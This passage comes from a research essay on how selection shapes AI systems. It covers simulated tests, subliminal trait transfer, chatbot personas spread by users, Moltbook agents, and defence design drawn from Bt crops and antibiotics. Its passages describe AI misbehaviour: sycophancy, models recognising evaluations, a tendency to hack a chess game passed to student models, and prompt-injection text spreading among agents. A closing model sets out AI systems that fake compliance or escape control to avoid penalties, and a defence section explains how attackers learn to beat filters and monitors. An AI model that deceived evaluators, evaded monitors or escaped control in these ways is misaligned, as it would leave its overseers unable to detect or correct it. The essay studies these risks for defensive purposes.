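4. Dividing by 2π gives arccos(ρ)/2π. This equals the formula above, because arccos(ρ) = π/2 − arcsin(ρ).

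At ρ = 0 the wedge is a quarter of the circle, so the share is 25%. The share falls to 16.7% at ρ = 0.5, about 10% at ρ = 0.8 and zero at ρ = 1. So even a test that tracks true value quite closely gives many harmful beliefs a good score.

#### What selection does to it

Each question in the simulated test activates a small random set of beliefs, and a model's score depends on the average *a* of those beliefs. A model's chance of being copied is proportional to *e* raised to the power β*F*, where *F* is its score and β (beta) sets the strength of selection. At β = 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be copied. In the basic version, the copies are exact.

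At ρ = 0, the share of beliefs that were both harmful and high-scoring rose from 25% to an average of 34.7% over 50 runs. The test favours models with many high-scoring beliefs, regardless of whether those beliefs are harmful. If selection had removed every low-scoring belief, half of the remaining beliefs would be harmful, so the share would be 50%. The share stayed well below that because the simulation copies whole models, including the few low-scoring beliefs of a model whose beliefs mostly score high.

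At ρ = 0, the test should increase the share of high-scoring beneficial beliefs as much as the share of high-scoring harmful ones, so these results don't show that it favoured harm. Selection made the models look better, but their average true value ended at −0.03, close to the starting average of zero.

Stronger selection hardly changed the result. In runs using a test with some connection to true value, the final share of harmful high-scoring beliefs stayed between 19.0% and 21.4% across all the values of β that Eicher tried. We should expect this from exact copying, which can only spread the models that exist at the start, so stronger selection produces much the same result sooner.

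A second version draws beliefs from three clusters. The average test score and true value are 0.7 and 0.7 for benign beliefs, 0.2 and 0.1 for neutral beliefs, and 0.7 and −0.7 for deceptive beliefs. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 31.8% of the final beliefs scored well and did harm. When 50% came from that cluster, the share was 55.3%.

The first of these results, a rise from 10% to almost 32%, compares two different measures. The 10% is the size of the deceptive cluster, while the 32% includes every belief with a positive score and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from. Because the clusters are spread out, some neutral and even benign beliefs meet both conditions at the start. If the other two clusters are equally large, each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5, and score and value are unrelated within a cluster, about 24% of all beliefs meet both conditions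 at the start. With a standard deviation of 1, the figure is 26%. On these assumptions, the share rises from about a quarter to about a third, much as in the first version.

The reason for the increase is also similar. Neutral beliefs score low, so selection tends to remove them. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average score, so the test can't distinguish between them.

Eicher next added mutation, which replaces some of a copy's beliefs with random ones. Under strong selection, the average test score reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation, but true value remained slightly below zero. The rise in score came from cumulative selection of the kind the breeder's equation describes.

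#### Which changes to testing helped

Eicher then compared several changes to the test with a baseline. Replacing old questions with ones aimed at common harmful beliefs did not help by itself, and average true value fell by 0.060. Gradually raising the correlation between score and true value, as if evaluators were learning to recognize harm, reduced the share of harmful high-scoring beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. It also lowered test scores, which could discourage developers from using it.

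Combining the new questions, the rising correlation and mutation gave the best results. The share of harmful high-scoring beliefs fell by 8.7 points and true value rose by 0.122, while test scores stayed about the same. This is plausibly because mutation supplied new beliefs and the test favoured the beneficial ones more as it improved. But the baseline had no mutation, and Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so we can't say how much each contributed.

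The improving test is also more of an assumption than a method, because Eicher raises the correlation directly, whereas a real developer would have to find out how to raise it. It is a "relatively trivial conclusion", as Eicher says of the simplest simulation, that better tests let through less harm.

Other assumptions probably make selection look more important than it is. Only the test affects which models get copied, so a model that causes a disaster is copied as often as a harmless one with the same score. But real developers hear about incidents, lose customers and retrain models. In the first version, half of all beliefs start out harmful, and nothing suggests that this is true of a trained model.

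The simulation is too optimistic in other respects. Its beliefs work independently and have the same value during a test as outside it. No simulated model can recognize a test and change its behaviour the way Ofria's programs did.

The percentages therefore can't serve as forecasts for real AI systems, but the geometry applies more generally. If a test measures value imperfectly, choosing models by their scores will also preserve some harmful traits that score well.

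### Pressure inside training

Training can also favour behaviour that only looks good, even when no one chooses which models to copy by their scores. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that assistants trained on human feedback tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned agents to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting, and the agents' harmful behaviour also increased.

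People's approval has the same role here as the test score in Eicher's simulation. It favors answers that please people, whether or not the answers are true or harmless. Both results fit Drexler's worry about AI that is too good at pleasing people.

Test recognition could also make a model look better than it is. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may well do better.

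Selection among models isn't needed to explain their ability to recognize tests, since models also learn about testing from their training text. But an undesigned filter could make this ability more common if models that behaved well only during tests passed more often and left more descendants.

None of these studies shows this happening. The flattery and the harmful behaviour arose during the training of individual models, and Needham and colleagues compared finished models without tracing whether test recognition had helped any of them get copied. To check, researchers could start with many fine-tuned versions of one model and run two lines for several generations, choosing parents by safety-test score in one line and at random in the other. If behaviour outside the tests got worse only in the first line, selection by the tests would be the likely cause.

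## Text and habits that pass from one AI system to another

A prompt can spread through thousands of chatbots without changing any of their models, and a habit can last longer than the model that first had it. In these cases, people or machines copy the text or habit, and the models are part of its environment. How far selection can build on these texts and habits depends on how heritable they are, which depends on how faithfully they are copied.

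### How faithful each kind of copying is

People usually paste shared prompts word for word, but a prompt's effect carries over less reliably because it also depends on the model. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) tried a few prompts meant to bring out a mystical persona in ChatGPT, and they worked about half of the time. People also share prompts for getting past chatbots' safeguards, and they tend to stop sharing them once the prompts no longer work.

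Agents that read each other's messages copy much less. An agent normally writes a new reply that keeps only part of the earlier message's subject and style. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) measured this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The features of an opening post faded with a half-life of 0.58 replies in threads that people had probably started and 0.72 replies in threads that agents had probably started on their own. At those rates, about 30% of the post's distinctive features survive one reply in the first group and 38% in the second. After three replies, about 3% and 6% survive.

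An agent's memory can carry text from one conversation to the next. On Moltbook, each agent's personality is in a file called SOUL.md, which stays the same until a person or program edits it. ChatGPT's memory of past chats is probably less exact, since the system has to choose what to retrieve. Remembered text reaches another agent only if someone copies the file or the agent repeats the text where other agents will read it.

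Training on another model's output is the least precise form of transmission, because the new model mostly learns tendencies rather than exact wording. It can pick up a preference that runs through many texts, even though particular sentences are usually lost. That preference can also grow stronger if people choose which texts to keep.

### When people keep the outputs they like

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. JourneyDB, a dataset developers can use to train other models, contains these enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when each new model trains on people's favourite outputs from the previous one.

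They assume that every possible output *x* has a hidden reward *r*(*x*), which stands for how much people like it. The model produces *K* outputs, and a person picks one of them with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. The next model learns to produce outputs exactly as often as people picked them:

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) × *H*(*x*)

*H*(*x*) = average of *K*e^*r*(*x*) / (e^*r*(*x*) + the sum of e^*r* over the other *K* − 1 outputs)

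- *p*ₜ(*x*) is how often the model in round *t* produces *x*.
- *H*(*x*) is how often people pick *x*, relative to picking at random. The average is over the rivals that *x* might face.

*H* is the relative fitness of the Price equation. Because the model learns the selected outputs perfectly, the transmission term is zero and only the selection term remains. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^*r* rises in every round as long as outputs differ in reward, and that it approaches the highest value the first model could reach. Nobody has to write the reward down, and the training algorithm never receives the rejected outputs.

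Suppose a chatbot opens 10% of its answers with a compliment. Users see two answers at a time, and when only one has a compliment, they pick it three times out of four. If *p* is the current share of answers with compliments, the next share follows from two cases:

1. Both answers have a compliment with probability *p*². The pick then has one too.
2. Exactly one does with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and users pick it three quarters of the time.

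The new share is *p*² + 1.5*p*(1 − *p*), or 1.5*p* − 0.5*p*². A starting share of 10% rises to 14.5% after one round and to 95% after ten.

Fresh real data slow this down. If curated outputs make up a fraction *s* of the training data, the new share is (1 − *s*) times the share in the real data, plus *s* times the result above. Assume that 10% of the real answers contain a compliment:

| Curated outputs in the training data | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
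|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.5% | 51% | 95% | 100% |
| 90% | 14% | 40% | 71% | 81% |
| 50% | 12% | 16% | 17% | 17% |

The outcomes differ so much because compliments can keep spreading from a tiny start only when curated outputs make up more than two thirds of the data. While compliments are rare, picking multiplies their share by about 1.5 per round. If curated outputs are half of the data, that factor drops to 0.75, so compliments would die out if the real data didn't keep resupplying them.

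Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They kept the generated pictures that a second program classified most confidently. They didn't select by class, but the classes became increasingly unequal in size over ten rounds of retraining. When real pictures made up two thirds of the data, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

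If people could choose among a very large number of outputs, *t* rounds would produce the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train a model deliberately on people's preferences. The penalty for departing from the original model would be 1/*t*. An auditor who saw only the finished model couldn't tell whether its developer had trained it to satisfy those preferences on purpose or had just trained it on popular outputs.

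In the theory, the loop only shifts the model toward the best outputs it could already produce. The proof also assumes that people's tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead studies users who gradually come to like what the model shows them, a feedback loop like those in performative prediction. Without real data, any output with a large enough head start can displace all the others. If there is enough real data, the system always reaches the same end state, wherever it started.

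An experiment that left out this selection shows that it matters. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait such as sycophancy or a mystical "bliss" persona, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this for several rounds. The trait usually held steady or faded. In 270 runs with free-form documents, it grew clearly stronger in only 12, and growth usually came with worse writing. One model with a "lucky" persona ended up producing almost nothing but emojis.

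Copying alone rarely strengthened a trait, but traits grew reliably when the researchers trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's and started that training from the predecessor. When they started from the original model each time, the growth mostly disappeared.

### Habits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preference from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

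1. Researchers instruct one model, the "teacher", to love cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

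The student may then say "cat" much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

As a control, Cloud and colleagues used students built on a different base model from the teacher's. A love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example, so the numbers probably don't contain a coded message about owls that any capable reader could pick up. They also proved that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, a small enough step toward imitating the teacher on *any* data can't move it away from the teacher overall. Roughly, a change that makes the teacher like owls also slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. A student that started from the same parameters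 picks up some of the liking for owls when it learns to produce similar numbers.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student model trained on these answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. As a control, they trained a second student on the same instructions but with answers from the original model, and it scored 26.6%. The two datasets differed only in which model wrote the answers.

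The same team passed on a tendency to cheat by steering a teacher to hack a computer chess game and training students on its number sequences. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the text. On a harder task, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, students trained on text alone learned the format of the answers but none of the skill. Published text may therefore pass on habits more easily than difficult new abilities.

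#### How much a shared base matters

Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether teacher and student need the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through number data between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, Qwen named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before.

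In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between different models, most of which were very small. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed the trait more strongly than every control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models had started from different random parameters and received their training data in a different order, only 19% of students did, typically by 0.8 points. Transfer apparently doesn't require a shared base, but the effect is usually tiny without one.

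Nief and colleagues consider this transfer fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they updated all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and uses less computation. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer with full updates in a model with 160 million parameters. The evidence that context matters is stronger. In one of Nief's tests, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training.

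#### Ten generations of owls

Testing whether a habit can last requires more than one step of transfer. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then built ten successive generations. Each was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on filtered numbers from the previous generation.

The first model mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about choosing an animal. Averaged over three chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. In the later generations, each model kept about 93% of the previous model's rate. The transmission term was still negative, so the habit could hold its level only if some other advantage in getting copied made up for the loss. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three chains because their teachers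 produced plenty of usable numbers, so other chains might pass on the habit less well.

A trait can also change as it is copied. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher model's favourite affected how much the student model liked other colours, with these effects forming clusters. Copying errors of this kind tend to lead to related preferences, unlike random changes in a program.

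#### Why content filters can miss it

A content filter looks for words, topics or instructions that it should remove. In these experiments, the habit is in the statistics of the data, and no single line contains anything to object to. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number, and small Pythia models still showed 40 to 92% of the original transfer.

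Filtering sometimes worked by accident. One of Vo's teacher models that preferred owls kept answering in words instead of numbers, so the filter removed nearly all its output and the owl preference disappeared. Teachers that preferred owls just as strongly but kept to numbers passed the preference on. A filter like this lets habits through when they don't visibly change the data.

Testing the student can also miss an inherited trait. When tested without the system prompt used in training, Vo's tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers, although measurements of its internal activity still showed traces of the preference. The risk of hidden inheritance is probably highest within a single developer's model family or among the many descendants of one open model, since these models often share a base.

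### Chatbot personas that users pass on

In the spring of 2025, many ChatGPT users began to report that their chatbot had "awakened". Lopez read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. The chatbots had taken on personas that wrote about spirals, recursion and their self-awareness. Users posted the personas' manifestos, started forums for them and campaigned for AI rights.

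Many also shared texts that could recreate the personas. Lopez uses "seeds" for short prompts that bring out this general kind of persona, and "spores" for longer records that restore a particular one. A spore can move a persona to a new chat or another company's model. Some manifestos were explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models. Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025, according to *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026).

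Lopez thinks most of the personas were parasitic, meaning they reinforced users' false beliefs and got users to spread the personas, probably without planning to. The essay *Persona Parasitology* adds that the pattern of text is what gets copied, and the persona is more like a symptom. If so, a persona can be friendly, or even sincerely kind, while the pattern that produces it spreads at users' expense.

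But much of the resemblance between cases may have come from the model, rather than from one persona descending from another. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp increase at the start of April, days after an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most of them. Cases became less common in August, when OpenAI temporarily withdrew that model. Users were also upset to find that strangers had posted "their" insights, which Lopez takes as a sign that the themes had arisen independently.

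Private conversations provide similar evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. We can't infer from this sample how common such claims are in general, but it suggests that a chatbot can make them often over a long conversation, even without a shared prompt.

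Users' beliefs also explain part of the spread. One reader of Lopez's post argued that anyone who believed a chatbot was a sentient being in trouble would naturally help it, so misguided altruism was a better description than parasitism. Lopez replied that the persona could harm people whatever their motives. Both can be right, since the beliefs explain why people copy the texts, and the copying still affects which texts become common.

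Lopez gathered the cases by searching public posts, which misses any personas whose users don't post. Spreading would therefore look typical of these personas even if it were rare.

We can roughly estimate a reproduction number to see whether seeds could sustain the phenomenon. Suppose 1,000 people read a seed, 1% try it, it works for half of them, and one in ten of those posts a new seed. Each seed then leads to 0.5 new ones, so seeds alone would die out. Only the "half" comes from Lopez's trials, and the other figures are guesses, but real audiences were often small. Brinsa (2026) notes in *A Religion With No Church*, a commentary on a report in The Verge, that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement.

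*Persona Parasitology* proposes a test for selection. If selection is strong, different types of persona should have appeared by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting. The habits that help a persona spread should also last longer than decorative features such as spirals. If personas still looked uniform, that would count against strong selection. Press reports from August and September 2026 still describe the same spiral themes, but they draw on Lopez's 2025 cases, so they hardly test the prediction.

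The manifestos seem unlikely to strengthen the personas merely by entering training data. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, a closely similar trait, "bliss", mostly held steady or faded when models trained on their predecessors' writing. But those experiments were far smaller than the training of a commercial model.

### Agents copying agents on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion, "Crustafarianism", and begun writing manifestos against humanity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and says that no human users take part. But security researchers found that about 17,000 people ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time, and a flaw let people post as any agent.

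Li used timing to separate the agents' own activity from people's. The agents' software activates them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, so very irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting the agent. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts each, about 15% posted regularly, 55% posted very irregularly, and the rest fell in between. Of six viral themes, none began with a clearly autonomous agent, and one came from the platform's own design.

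An outage that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours provided a check on the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports the idea that irregular agents had more attentive owners, but it doesn't show that the owners wrote the posts. An agent on an unreliable computer could also look irregular, so the percentages are rough.

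An earlier study that Li cites found that about a third of messages on Moltbook duplicated viral templates. Much of this duplication may have had causes other than agents copying each other. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data, with timing coordinated to within a second. One operator posting the same text from several accounts produces duplicates without any agent imitating another. The platform also gave agents a file of suggested activities, and agents with the same suggestions will write similar posts independently.

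*Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public posts alone can't show how much of Crustafarianism came from people. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the agents' interaction may be largely a thin imitation of human social media, though it leaves open the possibility that agents have a less familiar kind of social behaviour.

Whatever started the themes, changes to them were unlikely to accumulate. More than 93% of comments received no reply, and most of what made a post distinctive was gone after one reply. Some posts also contained instructions meant to hijack the agents that read them, and these instructions could spread if the agents repeated them.

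Researchers could measure copying directly by giving a harmless, unusual phrase to a few randomly chosen agents and recording which other agents read their posts. If agents that had read the phrase used it more often than similar agents that had not, they would be copying it. Following the phrase through several rounds would also show whether the wordings that spread furthest became more likely to be copied.

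## How the design of a defence changes what survives

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that trying to contain an evolving AI can make it harder to contain, because control that is not completely effective "will select for the capability to circumvent the control". They compare this to heavy use of antibiotics, which promotes resistant bacteria. Boudry, who quotes the passage, disputes much of their paper but agrees with this point.

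A defence can make a trait more common among self-copying agents if the trait helps them survive and their copies inherit it. Suppose security software removes 99% of ordinary agents in each round but only 50% of those that use a certain disguise. A disguised agent is 50 times as likely to survive each round. If one agent in a million has the disguise at first and all survivors copy themselves equally fast, disguised agents will outnumber the others after four rounds.

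But the passage's claim that imperfect containment is "bound to undermine its own efficiency" is too strong. It doesn't apply to agents that survive by luck. Even when the disguise works, each survivor has to leave two copies on average to make up for the half that the software removes. If survivors average only 1.5 copies, disguised agents become a larger share of a population that is dying out.

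Vaccination eradicated smallpox even though the vaccines never protected everyone. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated. Imperfect control can therefore succeed completely, but it rarely does. Farmers and doctors have spent decades working out how to make success more likely.

### High doses and refuges

Since 1996, farmers have planted cotton, maize and other crops that contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and produce proteins that are toxic to certain insects. The designers expected insects to evolve resistance. According to *Towards evolutionary predictions*, they chose toxins to which resistance was rare and recessive, meaning that an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene, one from each parent, to survive. Regulators then required a strategy with two parts:

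1. The crop produces enough toxin to kill nearly all insects that have only one copy of the gene.
2. Farmers also plant a *refuge*, an area of ordinary crops where susceptible insects survive.

The few resistant moths from the Bt field then mostly mate with the many susceptible moths from the refuge. Their offspring have only one copy of the resistance gene, so they die if they feed on Bt plants.

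To see how much difference each part makes, suppose that 0.1% of the gene copies in a million insects are resistant. About 2,000 insects have one resistant copy, and only one has two. The table shows the share of resistant copies after one generation, assuming that all insects in the refuge survive and that Bt plants kill every insect without enough resistance.

| | No refuge | 5% refuge | 25% refuge |
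|---|---|---|---|
| An insect needs two copies to survive | 100% | 0.102% | 0.100% |
| One copy is enough | 50% | 1.9% | 0.4% |

In the first row, a 5% refuge almost stops resistance from spreading. In the second row, the resistant share rises 19-fold in one generation with the same refuge, and still rises fourfold with a 25% refuge.

Arizona had conditions like those in the first row. *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* reports that Bt cotton killed virtually all susceptible pink bollworms, a moth whose larvae eat cotton, and that resistance was fully recessive. The rules required a refuge of at least 5% ordinary cotton, and farmers complied in 70 to 100% of Bt fields, depending on the region. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* reports that ordinary cotton made up more than 25% of the state's crop every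 year from 1996 to 2005, and that the moth stayed susceptible. The refuges were not the only reason, because resistance was also incomplete and made insects less fit where there was no toxin.

From 2006, growers and scientists in the southwestern United States also released large numbers of sterile moths, so that any resistant survivor would probably mate with one and leave no offspring. *Biotechnology and Solutions* reports that resistance did not increase over four years and that the number of pink bollworms in Bt fields fell by more than 99%. The pest has since disappeared from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States and northern Mexico. Neither measure was perfect, but together they removed the population before it could adapt.

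Other places did worse. Pink bollworms in India became resistant to two Bt toxins, and those in Pakistan to one. Worldwide, the number of cases in which resistance made a Bt crop noticeably less effective rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020, according to *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*. In some pests, one copy of the resistance gene is enough to make an insect resistant, as *Dominant Inheritance of Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Corn in Busseola fusca* found in an African stem borer. *Strong oviposition preference for Bt over non-Bt maize in Spodoptera frugiperda* describes a moth that prefers to lay its eggs on Bt maize, so a refuge might produce fewer susceptible moths than its size suggests.

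Refuges are hard to adapt to software because they rely on mating. A resistant moth passes on only half its genes, whereas a person who shares a jailbreak passes on the whole prompt. Leaving some systems unprotected would help only if the ability to get past defences made variants less competitive than ordinary ones on those systems. It would also expose the users of those systems to harm, just as farmers lose part of the crop in a refuge.

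### Two measures at once

Combining measures translates better to AI systems. If one variant in a million can survive one measure, and one in a million can survive a second, unrelated measure, then only one in 10¹² can survive both. In a population of a billion, either measure alone would leave about 1,000 survivors, but the chance of even one variant surviving both is about 0.1%.

The defender has to use both measures from the start. If the defender relies on the first measure until it fails, the 1,000 survivors can grow back to a population of a billion, all resistant to that measure. About 1,000 of these will also resist the second. When the measures are used one after the other, resistance to both takes two one-in-a-million events, which are far more likely than a single event with odds of one in 10¹².

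Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs so that another will kill bacteria that resist the first. In a trial that Britain's Medical Research Council reported in 1950, resistant bacteria developed in about two thirds of the patients who received only streptomycin and about a tenth of those who also received a second drug. Crop developers likewise put two toxins into the same cotton plant, so that an insect resistant to one would die from the other. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* calls this "redundant" killing. It stops working once resistance to the first toxin is common, because most insects then face only one toxin that can kill them. Insects in India have become resistant to both toxins, so adding a second one is not a permanent solution.

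Two filters with a shared weakness fail together more often than independent filters would. Suppose two spam filters both read only text, and one message in ten million has its sales pitch in a picture. That message gets past both filters, so the joint failure rate is at least 1 in 10 million, which is 100,000 times the rate of 1 in 10¹² for independent filters. Among a billion messages, about 100 would get through this way.

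A defender can check for this by collecting variants that beat one filter and testing them on the other. In the spam example, about one in ten would pass, so adding the second filter makes the defence only ten times as strict, rather than a million times. Two AI monitors built from the same base model probably share more weaknesses than two that different companies trained separately. A second monitor also costs money and blocks more legitimate activity, so it's hardly worth adding if it fails on the same cases as the first.

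### Rotation

Another approach is to use one measure at a time and switch before resistance to it becomes common. This requires resistance to fade while the measure is out of use, which can take a long time. Suppose resistant variants leave 5% fewer copies per round than others when the measure is out of use. If one round of strong filtering made them 50 times as common relative to the others, it would take about 76 rounds without the filter to reverse the change. If resistant variants leave as many copies as the others without the filter, resistance doesn't fade.

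A trial in eight European intensive care units, published in 2018, compared rotating antibiotics every few weeks with giving successive patients different antibiotics, known as mixing. About 23% of patients carried resistant bacteria during rotation and 22% during mixing, so rotation showed no advantage. Attackers can also save an old technique and reuse it later, as some spammers seem to have done.

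Rotation can even make matters worse. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that a population can grow when people alternate between two sets of rules, even though each set alone would wipe it out. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, A and B. Under the first set, each A leaves two Bs and each B leaves no descendants. Under the second, each B leaves two As and each A leaves no descendants. Either set alone ends the population within two generations. But if a population of As faces the first set, then the second, and so on, it doubles every generation.

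This example is artificial, but it gives defenders a reason to test a schedule as a whole rather than test each rule separately and assume that switching between them is safe.

### Changing what attackers can learn and keep

Software defenders, unlike farmers, can hide the result of a test. The two unrelated measures described earlier each stop all but one variant in a million. An attacker who can see which measure blocked a message needs about a million tries to beat the first and another million to beat the second, provided that the two tricks work together. If the attacker learns only whether a message passed both, random search takes about 10¹² tries. So telling users exactly why a system blocked them makes the system easier to beat, although honest users need the same explanation to correct a mistake.

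Delaying the response to an attack also gives attackers less feedback. Valve's anti-cheat system for computer games can detect a cheat and wait before banning the player. A cheat maker who learns of each failure within a day can go through 365 rounds of changes in a year. If bans come in batches every four weeks, the same person gets only 13 rounds, and may not know which of several changes led to the ban. However, honest players may have to play against detected cheaters for up to four weeks. Delay would be a bad defence against a self-copying program whose number of copies doubles every day.

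Defenders can also mislead attackers with decoys, such as fake files or servers. *Co-ADAM* simulated this for networks of industrial devices. The full version of its defender scored 95 points. A version trained against attackers that did not improve scored 146, but it failed in tests against attackers that adapted. The defender scored 226 against attackers that never became suspicious of decoys. A company could easily overestimate its decoys in the same way if it tested them only on attackers who had never seen them before.

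Limiting the number of tries makes an attacker less likely to find a rare successful variant. If one variant in a million works and an account allows 100 tries a day, an attacker needs about 10,000 account-days to find one. Language models have made variants easy to write, so limits on testing are probably more useful than limits on writing. But limits on testing inconvenience heavy legitimate users, and they do little if an attacker can open thousands of accounts or test against a private copy of the filter.

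Defenders can also make successful methods harder to pass on. A company can start every agent from a clean, approved copy, so that a trick one agent discovers doesn't reach the next through its memory. The agents then lose useful lessons too, unless someone reviews their memories and decides which to keep. Defenders can't erase an attacker's notes, but they can give each server different passwords and settings, so that notes from one break-in help less with the next, though this makes the servers harder to maintain.

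Varied tests make it harder for a variant to specialize. If each message meets one of ten filters at random, a variant that can beat only one filter gets through 10% of the time. It will still spread if each success leads to more than ten new messages, but a variant that beats all ten will do much better. Changing only the questions may not be enough, as Eicher found in simulations. Ofria's programs also kept evading a test after its inputs became random. The tests should therefore differ in what they measure, although this makes their results harder to compare, which is a problem for a regulator who wants a consistent standard.

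Stopping new releases at the source may be simpler than removing agents faster. Suppose people release 100 self-copying agents per generation, and each agent leaves 0.9 copies on average. Every line eventually dies out, but the releases sustain a population of 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Halving the number of releases halves this population. Faster removal would have to cut the average number of copies per agent from 0.9 to 0.8 to do the same.

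If releases keep growing, so does the population, even though each line is dying out. Cadotte applies this to a company whose own agents are allowed to copy themselves and sometimes produce unauthorized copies. As the authorized population expands, it can produce unauthorized copies faster than monitoring removes them. Fewer releases would also mean fewer chances for a rare change to push the reproduction number above 1, as in the earlier malware example. But limiting releases would deprive people who would have used the agents legitimately, and it is too late to stop the first release of models that people can already download.

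### When penalties reward pretending

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a November 2026 paper by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, models what happens when people penalize AI systems that appear to act in their own interest. The penalty reduces the number of copies that such a system leaves, for example because companies deploy it less. There are four types of system, and each passes its type on to its copies:

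- *Self-directed* systems use all their resources to make more copies.
- *Compliant* systems help people, at some cost to their own copying.
- *Display* systems are self-directed but pay a cost to look compliant.
- *Escape* systems pay a cost to copy themselves outside human control.

In the paper's numerical example, compliance reduces the number of copies a system leaves by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time. The table shows how many copies each type leaves, as a share of what an unpenalized self-directed system would leave.

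| Type | 10% penalty | 30% penalty | 90% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

A weak penalty leaves self-directed systems ahead. A very strong one hurts compliant systems too, because evaluators sometimes penalize them by mistake, so it pays better to look compliant than to be compliant. Compliance wins only if the penalty π satisfies

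*c* / (1 − 2ε + *c*ε) < π < (*d* − *c*) / (ε(1 − *c*))

- *c* is the cost of compliance.
- ε (epsilon) is the evaluators' error rate.
- *d* is the cost of display or escape, whichever is cheaper.

The left side comes from comparing compliance with self-direction, and the right side from comparing it with the easier form of evasion. In the example, compliance is the best option for penalties between 12.3% and 55.6%. This range depends heavily on the error rate. If evaluators err 5% of the time, the upper limit rises above 100%, so no penalty is too strong. If they err 30% of the time, the lower limit (23.3%) exceeds the upper limit (18.5%), so no penalty makes compliance the best option. Reducing evaluation errors may therefore help more than increasing the penalty.

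The upper limit depends on the assumption that evaluators never catch a display system. If they caught display systems at least as often as they wrongly penalized compliant ones, compliance would beat display at any penalty, as long as it also took less effort. Real evaluators probably catch some display systems and miss others, so one would have to measure how often they catch them and how often they wrongly penalize compliant systems.

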